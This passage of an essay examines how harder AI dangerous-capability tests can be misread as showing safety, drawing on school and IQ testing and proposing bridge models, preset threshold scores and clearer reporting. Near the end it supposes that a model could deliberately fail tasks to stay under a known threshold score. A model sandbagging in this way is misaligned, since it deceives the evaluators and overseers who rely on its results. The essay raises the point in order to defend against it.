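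*Mixed Bag for N.Y. State Students in Second Year of Common-Core Tests* (Ujifusa, 2014) reported that the share of pupils proficient in maths rose from about 31% to 36% in the second year, while the share proficient in English barely changed. Given the Koretz study, the five-point rise in maths may not all reflect better maths skills.

### A fixed IQ cut-off on a changed scale

The closest parallel to a danger threshold comes from intelligence testing, because psychologists kept the same cut-off when the scale beneath it moved.

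An IQ score compares a person with a national sample whose average score the publisher sets at 100. For much of the twentieth century, each generation did better on these tests than the last, a trend psychologists call the Flynn effect. In the United States the gain was about 0.3 points a year. Scores therefore drifted upwards as a test's sample went out of date, then dropped at once when the publisher issued a new version with a new sample.

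An IQ below about 70 is one of the main signs of intellectual disability. When a new version of the Wechsler scale, the most widely used children's test, came out in 1991, the cut-off stayed at 70. A 2003 study by Kanaya, Scullin and Ceci covered 8,944 special education assessments from nine American school districts. Children with scores near 70 lost nearly 6 points on average when they moved to the new version, according to Science News' *IQ Yo-Yo*. Among children who took the old version and then the new one, the proportion who scored just below 70 and received a recommendation for special education tripled.

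For comparison, *Longitudinal IQ Trends in Children Diagnosed with Emotional Disturbance* (Kanaya and Ceci, 2018), by two of the original researchers, reports that children who took the old version twice gained less than a point, and that diagnoses of intellectual disability among them did not increase significantly. So most of the extra diagnoses came from the new scale rather than from a change in the children.

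A shift of 5 points can more than double the number of children who score below the cut-off of 70, because few children score near it. If IQ follows the usual bell curve and an outdated sample inflates every score by 5 points, about 1.0% of children score below 70, compared with 2.3% with an up-to-date sample.

Psychologists are supposed to consider a child's social and practical skills as well as the score, but the cut-off evidently still had a strong influence on diagnoses. Scullin pointed out that for several years after a new version of the test appeared, two equally able children in one classroom could get different diagnoses because they had taken different versions.

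Kanaya and Ceci later studied 109 children with a diagnosis of emotional disturbance. The 25 who switched to the 1991 version lost 7.6 IQ points on average, while the 69 who took the previous version twice gained 1.8. Yet switching versions had no significant effect on whether children kept their diagnosis. Kanaya and Ceci had not expected this, and their sample may have been too small to detect an effect. But the result makes sense if that diagnosis depends mainly on a child's emotions and behaviour and has no IQ cut-off.

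Psychologists can correct for an outdated sample. *Wait, Where's the Flynn Effect on the WAIS-5?* gives the usual correction for diagnosing intellectual disability, which is to subtract 0.3 points from a person's score for each year since the publisher tested the sample. If that was 15 years ago, a score of 73 becomes 68.5, which is below the cut-off.

A developer that moves to a harder test but keeps its alert at the same score makes a mistake similar to the schools', with the opposite result. Lower scores pushed children across the cutoff and brought them extra attention, but they keep a model from triggering the alert.

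The new IQ scores also matched the cut-off's intended meaning better, because IQ is supposed to compare children with others of their own time. A danger threshold concerns real harm, so a harder test doesn't automatically make a fixed alert score more accurate.

### How England allows for the dip

Pupils in England usually take exams called GCSEs at 16 and A levels at 18, and the courses change every five to ten years. Ofqual expects the first pupils on a new course to do worse, because their teachers don't know it well and there are few past papers to practise on. Performance then recovers. On a graph the drop and recovery look like the tooth of a saw, so researchers call this the *sawtooth effect*.

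In its 2016 study, Ofqual used grade boundaries, the lowest marks that earn each grade, to estimate the recovery in more than 1,500 units of GCSE and A-level courses. Exam boards had been adjusting the boundaries to keep results steady, so rising boundaries suggested that pupils were earning more marks. On average the rise was equivalent to a change in results of about 2% a year for three years, then 0.5% a year. Examiners who compared pupils' work from different years, without relying on the boundaries, mostly found a similar pattern.

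Exam boards lower the grade boundaries to compensate the first pupils who take a new exam. They use the year group's earlier results to predict how many pupils should reach each grade, then set the boundaries to produce roughly that number. In August 2026 pupils received the first grades for new GCSE courses in French, German and Spanish. Ofqual had promised that going first would neither help nor harm them, and Ofqual's *GCSE, level 1 and 2 results 2026 at a glance* (2026) reports slightly higher results than in 2025 in all three languages. These grades don't show whether the quality of the pupils' work dipped.

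This protects pupils, but Newton explains in *What is the Sawtooth Effect?*, a report for Ofqual, that if boards hold results steady, nobody can use those results to tell whether pupils have learned more or less.

Ofqual therefore has a separate check for English and maths. Every year since 2017, apart from a break in the pandemic, a sample of 16-year-olds has taken the National Reference Test, which allows comparison between years. More than 13,500 pupils took part in 2026. According to Ofqual's *National Reference Test annual statement 2026* (2026), the share performing at grade 7 or above in maths had risen from 19.9% in 2017 to 23.9%.

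Ofqual treated only part of that rise as learning. About two thirds of it had happened by 2019, when Ofqual attributed it to the sawtooth effect and kept the grade boundaries unchanged. By 2026 Ofqual had seen a sustained rise beyond those first years, so it told exam boards to let slightly more pupils earn the higher grades. It also asks pupils how hard they tried. They reported less effort in 2026 than in 2017, but Ofqual calculated that this could not explain the improvement in maths.

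Only part of England's method suits a danger threshold. If an exam's questions are two marks harder, boards lower the boundary by two marks, and an evaluator should likewise lower an alert score when the tasks get harder. But Newton argues that the extra allowance for unprepared teachers, while fair when pupils from different years compete for the same places, is hard to justify for a qualification that certifies someone as competent to do a job. A danger threshold is more like that kind of qualification, since the harm is the same however the model became capable of causing it.

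### Where the comparison breaks down

Pupils' ability changes slowly. On England's reference test, the share at grade 7 or above in maths rose by 1.3 percentage points in the seven years after 2019. On Humanity's Last Exam, the best AI scores rose from about 8% to 59% in 20 months. Ofqual can reasonably suspect that a quick rise in scores after a reform comes mostly from familiarity with the new test, but an evaluator who assumed the same about AI models could dismiss a real gain in dangerous ability.

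Familiarity with a test also affects models and pupils differently. In the Koretz study, pupils lost much of their gain from preparation when they took a different test. A model's gains can be similarly narrow if its developer trains it on tasks like those in the test. But a model's scores can also rise because testers get better at eliciting what it can already do, in which case the first low score understated its ability.

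The AI case is easier to study in one respect, because evaluators can give a bridge model both tests on the same day, and taking the first doesn't affect its results on the second. The third-graders tested in 1986 and 1990 were different children, and children in special education often wait about three years between IQ tests.

The greatest difference is in how people react to a low score. In New York, low scores caused alarm, so officials had good reason to explain them, and the state released them with 18 supporting statements. Some headlines still made it sound as if the children had failed. Developers are under much less pressure to explain a low score on a dangerous capability test. Officials who are reassured by the score also have little reason to check it, while a parent worried by a bad result can look at the child's schoolwork or ask the teacher.

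## How can a report prevent the misreading?

New York's officials explained in advance that the 2013 school tests were harder, and many headlines still described a collapse. A warning of this kind may stop careful readers from comparing the new score with the old one, but it leaves them with nothing better to compare it with. A report on a harder dangerous capability test should include that better comparison:

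| What to report | The error it prevents |
|---|---|
| Scores of the same models on both tests (bridge models) | Taking a change of test for a change of model |
| The score at the threshold, fixed before the run | Treating 100% as the danger mark, or moving the mark after seeing the result |
| Scores of people on the same tasks | Calling a score low when experts do no better |
| Partial progress on long tasks | Treating an almost finished attack like one that never started |
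| Tools, attempts and computing budget | Taking a limit of the test for a limit of the model |
| A visible break in any chart | Seeing a trend in ability where the test changed |
| "Distance unknown" as a permitted conclusion | Turning weak evidence into a verdict of safety |

Evaluators already have most of this information or can get it by testing a few more models, but estimating the score at the threshold takes substantial work.

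### Separating a new test from a new model

Evaluators often change the test at about the time a developer brings out a new model, so two things change at once. Suppose the invented model, with an ability of 2, gets a successor with an ability of 3, which is exactly at the danger threshold. These are the scores of both models on both tests:

| | Old test | New test |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 88% | 5% |
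| New model | 95% | 12% |

A report can prevent the misreading if the evaluator also runs the old model on the new test and includes its score of 5%. Without that score, readers would see only the old model's 88% on the old test and the new model's 12% on the new one, a fall of 76 percentage points just as the developer's models became dangerous. The extra score lets them see that the change of test caused the whole drop from 88% to 5%, and that the new model then did better than the old one on the same test, raising the score from 5% to 12%.

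The parts add up exactly if we convert the scores to log-odds (the natural logarithm of the odds). Then 88% becomes 2, 5% becomes −3 and 12% becomes −2, and:

change in log-odds = change in ability − change in difficulty

Here that is −4 = 1 − 5. The model improved by 1 point while the test got 5 points harder.

On a real test, the estimated improvement has a margin of error, which is large when scores are near zero. If the new test has 100 tasks, the estimated improvement of 1 point has a margin of about 1.1 points either way, so the evaluator couldn't be sure that the model had improved at all. Reducing the margin to half a point would take roughly 500 tasks of difficulty 5, but only about 140 of difficulty 3. A bridge works best on tasks the bridge models sometimes solve, which is a good reason to keep some of the old, easier tasks in the new test.

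METR (2026) did much of this in January, when it enlarged its set of software tasks from 170 to 228. METR measures a model by its *time horizon*, the length of task, in human working time, that the model has a 50% chance of completing. It kept 155 of the old tasks (some with corrections), re-estimated 14 of the 33 previously measured models, and published the old and new estimates side by side. The estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, and the estimate for GPT-5 rose from 138 minutes to 214, although the models themselves had not changed.

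Some estimates fell and others rose, so no single conversion factor would have turned old results into new ones, and using only one bridge model would have been misleading about the change. An evaluator needs several bridge models, preferably of different strengths.

METR had also switched to new software for running the tests, so it ran five models on the old tasks with both systems. GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better with the old software. GPT-4o's estimate fell from 9.2 minutes to 6.0 with the new software, although the model and tasks were the same. This comparison let METR conclude that the software accounted for a relatively small share of the overall differences.

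METR's chart shows the old estimates in grey and the new ones in blue. Three early models have both colours because METR had only old estimates for them but used them in both trend lines. It calls the combined trend "stitched". The colours matter because the change of tasks altered the apparent speed of progress. For models since 2023, the horizon doubled every 165 days on the old tasks and every 131 days on the new ones. Anyone who added the new points to the old line could have mistaken part of that difference for an acceleration.

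A chart of the invented example should likewise have two separate lines, with the old model on both. It should also mark the score at the threshold on each test, 95% on the old one and 12% on the new one. Without those marks, readers would compare the scores with 100% instead of the threshold, even if the lines were separate.

### Fixing the score at the threshold

Running bridge models on both the old and new tests shows how much harder the new test is, but not what score would indicate dangerous capability. To set that cutoff, the evaluator has to estimate how a model at the danger threshold would score on the new test. The evaluator should do this before the run, because after a low result, a high cutoff will seem reasonable.

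Evaluators can base the estimate on experiments with people, as Goemans and colleagues suggest, or on earlier models, such as GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra, that a developer has already rated on other evidence. When neither is available, they can use the Angoff method, which examiners use to set pass marks. Each judge imagines a candidate who barely deserves to pass and estimates that candidate's chance of success on each question. The pass mark is the average of those chances. For a danger test, the borderline candidate would be a model that is barely able to cause the harm.

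Judges will disagree about how well a model at the danger threshold would score on the test, so the report should give the range of their estimates to show how much the conclusion depends on them. Suppose the tested model solves one task out of 20. If a model at the threshold would average 25%, it would solve one or none only about 2% of the time, so the result is good evidence of safety. If it would average 5%, it would solve one or none 74% of the time, so the result is almost no evidence of safety.

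### A misleading summary and a sound one

Here is how a developer might summarise the original invented example, in which one model takes both tests:

> The model solved 88% of our previous hacking suite, which had become too easy. It solved only 5% of our new, more realistic suite. These results confirm that the model remains well below the danger threshold.

Both numbers are correct, and the model really is below the threshold. But nothing in the summary supports "well below", and "only" invites the reader to measure the 5% against the 88% or against 100%. A sound version could read:

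> We replaced our hacking suite because leading models were solving nearly all of it. The same version of the model, with the same tools and budget, solved 44 of 50 tasks in the old suite and 1 of 20 in the new one. The new tasks are harder, so the drop doesn't mean the model has become less capable. Before the run, we estimated that a model at the danger threshold would solve two or three of the new tasks. Such a model would solve one or none about 29% of the time, so we can't use this result to rule out that the model has reached the threshold, and we don't know how far from the threshold it is. We are keeping the alert and the safeguards in place.

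The developer could support a more reassuring conclusion by adding 50 tasks near the threshold, at a difficulty of 3. The model would solve about 13 of them. A model at the threshold would solve about 25, and would solve 13 or fewer only about once in 2,000 runs of the test. If its experts were right about which tasks are near the threshold, the developer could then write that the model is below the threshold and estimate how far below.

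The summary should state the token limit because it can determine the result. In its study of how fast hacking skills are advancing, AISI limited models to 2.5 million tokens per task to keep results comparable over time, and it stated that this limit understates what models can do. GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks on every attempt under the limit, and it solved the sixth on every attempt when AISI removed the limit. A report that omitted the limit would have made its effect look like a gap in the model's ability.

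### Linking many tests at once

Different bridge models can take different pairs of tests. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) uses the overlaps among many benchmarks to put them all on one scale. If some models have taken tests A and B, and others have taken B and C, their results connect A to C even if no model has taken both A and C. The paper applies the two-parameter formula for single tasks to the average score on a whole benchmark, replacing each task's discrimination with a "slope" for each benchmark.

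Ho and colleagues placed 179 models on a single scale using 1,324 scores from 38 benchmarks, leaving out models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks. Each model gets one number, such as 1.77 for GPT-4o and 2.65 for GPT-5, and keeps its place on the scale when a harder benchmark is added. The best models improved by about 0.55 a year on this scale.

This would remove most of the apparent fall, but the method is weakest for new tests. Ho and colleagues think it probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because hardly any models have done well on them yet. When all the scores are low, the data can't determine both the difficulty and the slope. A score of 5% fits a test that is 3 points too hard for the model if the slope is 1, but only 1 point too hard if the slope is 3. If the difficulty is overestimated, a developer that sets its danger mark at solving half the test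 will think its models are further from that mark than they are.

The scale also reduces every model to one number. That number predicted scores fairly well, explaining on average 71% of the variation on benchmarks with more than 25 results. But Claude models tended to score higher than predicted on a coding benchmark and lower on one with images, where Gemini models tended to score higher. The 38 benchmarks are also general. A developer could add its hacking or biology tests to the scale only if enough models took them, and would still have to decide where on the scale the danger begins.

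Evaluators already use the scale to track the pace of progress. The research group Epoch AI, where most of the method's inventors work, maintains a current version, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR used it in November 2026 to assess Anthropic and found that progress since October 2025 had been about twice as fast as before. For a developer that relies on a safety buffer between rounds of testing, such a speed-up matters as much as any single score. In simulations, Ho and colleagues could detect a doubling of the pace within two or three months, but 38% of the simulations without a speed-up produced a false alarm, so they recommend using the method to prompt further investigation.

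### Measuring tasks in human time

Time horizons avoid the drop differently, by using a unit that has meaning outside the test. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, evaluators estimate how long each task takes a skilled person, then fit a curve to a model's success on tasks of different lengths. The horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50% success.

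In a simple version of the curve, the chance of success is h / (h + t), where h is the model's horizon and t is the length of the task. A model with a horizon of four hours would score 80% on a set of one-hour tasks and 20% on a set of 16-hour tasks. Both scores give the same horizon.

METR's own suite had a ceiling, however. In May 2026, METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. When a model solves nearly all the longest tasks, an evaluator can't tell where it would start to fail, and so can't set a good upper limit on its time horizon. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives the example of Claude Opus 4.6, for which METR's interval ran from 5 to 66 hours.

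In November METR added longer and harder tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports horizons of up to 27 hours for public models, compared with about an hour in March 2025, and a doubling time of about 3.6 months. The harder test led to a higher headline figure because the result is reported in hours of work rather than as the share of tasks solved.

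METR kept its new judgment tasks separate from this figure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models designed evaluations of AI in one of these tasks, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. This is another zero on a new, hard test, and to interpret it, readers would need to know how many designs by human researchers the same staff would have found useful. Another task, judging philosophical arguments, included a human comparison, and the models did worse than the humans.

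A task that takes people longer isn't always harder for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty for AI rises steadily with human time. Difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes of human time. Going from a time horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. An evaluator who used the time horizon to measure how far AI still had to go would have expected the two steps to take equally long.

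The human times are uncertain. In January, METR had measured times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and used estimates for the rest. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that this uncertainty changes doubling times by less than 10%, but that a systematic error as large as the differences between individual testers would multiply or divide the horizons by 2.3. Horizons are therefore better evidence of how fast models are approaching a threshold than of how close they are to it.

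Another criticism is that the tasks are unrealistic. Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that they leave out other people, scarce resources and mistakes with serious consequences, and that METR timed a small and biased sample of people. METR acknowledges that its tasks differ from real work, and OpenAI's figures suggest that the differences matter. OpenAI estimates in *Research acceleration* (2026) that its agents completed 46% of real research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. That implies a horizon of about three hours on OpenAI's own work, roughly a ninth of the 27 hours on METR's tasks. The ratio is only rough because the models and definitions of success differ, but a horizon in hours clearly depends on the set of tasks used to measure it.

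AISI's version for hacking uses a stricter standard. A model's horizon is the length of task that it completes 80% of the time, which was 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5. AISI timed experts on over a third of its tasks and relied on expert estimates for the rest. Only six tasks were eight hours or longer, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even under the token limit. Without the limit, success rates were so high that AISI couldn't calculate horizons.

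AISI also warns that its trend does not show when AI will reach any particular capability threshold. No developer defines its danger threshold in hours, so an evaluator who wanted to use a time horizon to measure the distance to a threshold would again need to work out the score at that threshold, this time in hours. They would have to argue, for example, that a certain kind of attack takes an expert 40 hours and contains no step that is unusually hard for a model.

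### Learning more from the saturated test

An evaluator may not have to rely on the harder test alone. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* examines whether models that solve the same tasks still differ in how they solve them. The researchers took benchmarks in science, mathematics, coding and hacking and kept only the tasks that the three strongest earlier models had all solved. They then had an AI judge read full transcripts of two models' successful work and compare the ability each showed. By including older models of known ability in the comparisons, they could predict how well a new model would do on harder tasks that the judge hadn't seen.

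For 16 models from late 2025 and early 2026, this cut the squared prediction error 5.3-fold, from 1.37 to 0.26. In ordinary units of ability, the typical error fell 2.3-fold, from about 1.2 points to about 0.5. The baseline was easy to beat because it gave every new model the average ability of the older ones, ignoring progress. The improvement was statistically significant only in coding and hacking, though hacking is one of the areas where it matters most for danger tests.

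In hacking tasks, the judge's error rose from 0.20 to 0.79 when it couldn't see the model's use of tools, and hiding the model's reasoning had almost the same effect. Outside evaluators often can't see a commercial model's reasoning, but the method still beat the baseline for all six such models the researchers tried, though they tried them only in coding.

It failed badly on the first reasoning models, which developers released in early 2025. The judges, working from older models that didn't reason at length, rated the new models' mathematical ability 2.1 to 3.0 points too low. Removing the reasoning from the transcripts roughly halved the squared error but left it far above the error for ordinary models. Evaluators most need a warning when a new kind of model appears. In the invented example, the threshold is only 1 point away, so an underestimate that large could make a model well past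 it look safe.

Still, the method takes little extra work once the old test has been run, and it can reveal a difference between models that scores alone miss. If a new model solves the saturated tasks in a much more capable way than its predecessor while both score zero on the new test, the evaluator has a reason to investigate further. A finding of no such difference deserves less trust, because of the failure with reasoning models.

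### What developers and institutes report now

None of the reports in the hacking and biology cases has everything on the list, though most items appear in at least one of them. OpenAI's results for Astra included a bridge model but not the score that would indicate the Critical threshold. OpenAI's policy provides for setting indicative scores in advance, so the company may well have them for some tests.

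Anthropic comes closest to preventing the misreading in its biology reporting, which includes human baselines, its own score thresholds and bridge models. For the new hacking set, Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 3 Pro left out bridge models, partial progress and the score that would correspond to the threshold. Readers needed these to judge how strongly the model's score of zero suggested safety.

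AISI publishes step counts, token limits and human time estimates. It can't publish the score that corresponds to a threshold in the same way, because developers set the thresholds. It could still give the score it would expect from a model at OpenAI's Critical level, if OpenAI supplied enough detail.

Differences between organisations make all this harder to use. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies of AI evaluation and safety, found that they use different protocols, numbers of attempts, judges and reporting conventions. It recommends fixing the number of attempts in advance and following a panel of models over time with every version locked. Such a panel would keep bridge models available. The survey also cites a review of 445 articles on benchmarks, only 16% of which used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, so many readers have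 probably had little practice with margins of error.

All the major developers have wording, such as "cannot rule out", for doubt about whether a model has reached a threshold. They have none for when a model is below the threshold but nobody knows how far below. Under Google's policy, that distance affects whether the company may update an alert, so a finding of "distance unknown" should count against updating it.

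### What the rules require

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and document the results. Developers can show that they comply by following the voluntary Code of Practice that the European Commission published in July 2025. The code's reporting requirements are fairly close to the list. Developers that sign its safety chapter must send the EU's AI Office a report on each model that explains how they elicited the model's abilities. The report must also compare scores with human baselines, where applicable, and across versions of the model and settings of the test.

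The comparison across versions doesn't necessarily connect scores on the new test to scores on the old one. A developer could satisfy the requirement with a table in which five versions of a model all score zero on the new test, without running any of them on the old test or reporting the old scores. The Code also requires measurable risk tiers and a justification of why the risk is acceptable, including the safety margin and the conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. Giving a score at the threshold would be a natural way to meet that requirement, but the Code doesn't require one for each test. The reports go to the AI Office, so the public may see only a summary.

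California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they define and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk, and a summary of the assessment for each new frontier model. Developers choose the form of the summary. The act also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except reasonable statements made in good faith. The ban would do little to prevent this mistake, because the misleading summary above contains no false number and a developer could sincerely believe it.

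### Is it practical?

Cost is a fair objection to human baselines, but not to most of the other items on the list. Running a bridge model takes much less time and money than building a test. Twelve runs of GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy cost about $2,000 at the median price, while AISI had spent five months on the range. Evaluating one more model usually takes METR at least one or two weeks, mostly because runs break and people have to check for cheating. Timing human experts is far more expensive. If three experts attempt each of 20 tasks and need 40 hours per task, they work 2,400 hours, which costs $360,000 at $150 an hour. An evaluator who can't afford this can time people on a sample of the tasks, use expert estimates for the others, and label them as estimates.

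Older models may no longer be available. METR skipped some in January because their developers had withdrawn them, and others, such as GPT-2, because they would have needed heavily modified tools. It ran two models on the new tasks shortly before they became unavailable. Developers can avoid this problem with their own models by keeping the files, and models that anyone can download remain available. The simplest precaution is to run the new test on current models while the old test is still in use, even if the new test isn't finished. Some of these will be the older models needed later to compare scores on the two tests.

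A more serious difficulty is that if the threshold score is public, a developer could tune a model to stay under it, and a model that learned the score could deliberately fail enough tasks to do the same. But the developer only has to fix the score before the run, so it could deposit the score with an outside auditor and release it with the results. If even that would reveal too much, the auditor could confirm that the threshold score existed and say how the model's result compared with it. METR's assessment of Anthropic worked partly this way, since METR saw evidence that Anthropic then redacted from the public version. The public had to trust METR for some of the assessment, which is still better than having to trust the developer.

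A deeper objection comes from Lewis (2026), who argues in *General capability* that no unit of AI ability stands for the same amount everywhere, as a degree Celsius does. If Lewis is right, a distance of 1 point has no fixed meaning, and it is meaningless to say that one model is twice as far from danger as another. This weakens precise claims about distance, including some of the arithmetic used here. It is much less of a problem for bridge models and threshold scores, which mainly require that a more able model tends to score higher on the same test. An evaluator can find that a model scores below the threshold without knowing how much ability a point represents.

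Evaluators can also use bridge models to check whether one scale is enough. If both tests measure the same ability, every bridge model's log-odds should fall by about the same amount from the old test to the new, harder one. If one model's log-odds fall by 5 and another's by 2, the tests probably measure different skills. The evaluator should then report those skills separately, for instance finding flaws, moving through a network and avoiding detection.

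Duvenaud's objection that nobody can say what a model at the threshold would score is the hardest to answer. This may be true of some dangers at present, and a made-up figure would give readers false confidence. But a developer that doesn't know what score would be worrying also has no basis for calling 5% reassuring. It can report the score, explain why it has no threshold score to compare it with, and treat the model's distance from the threshold as unknown until it has better evidence.
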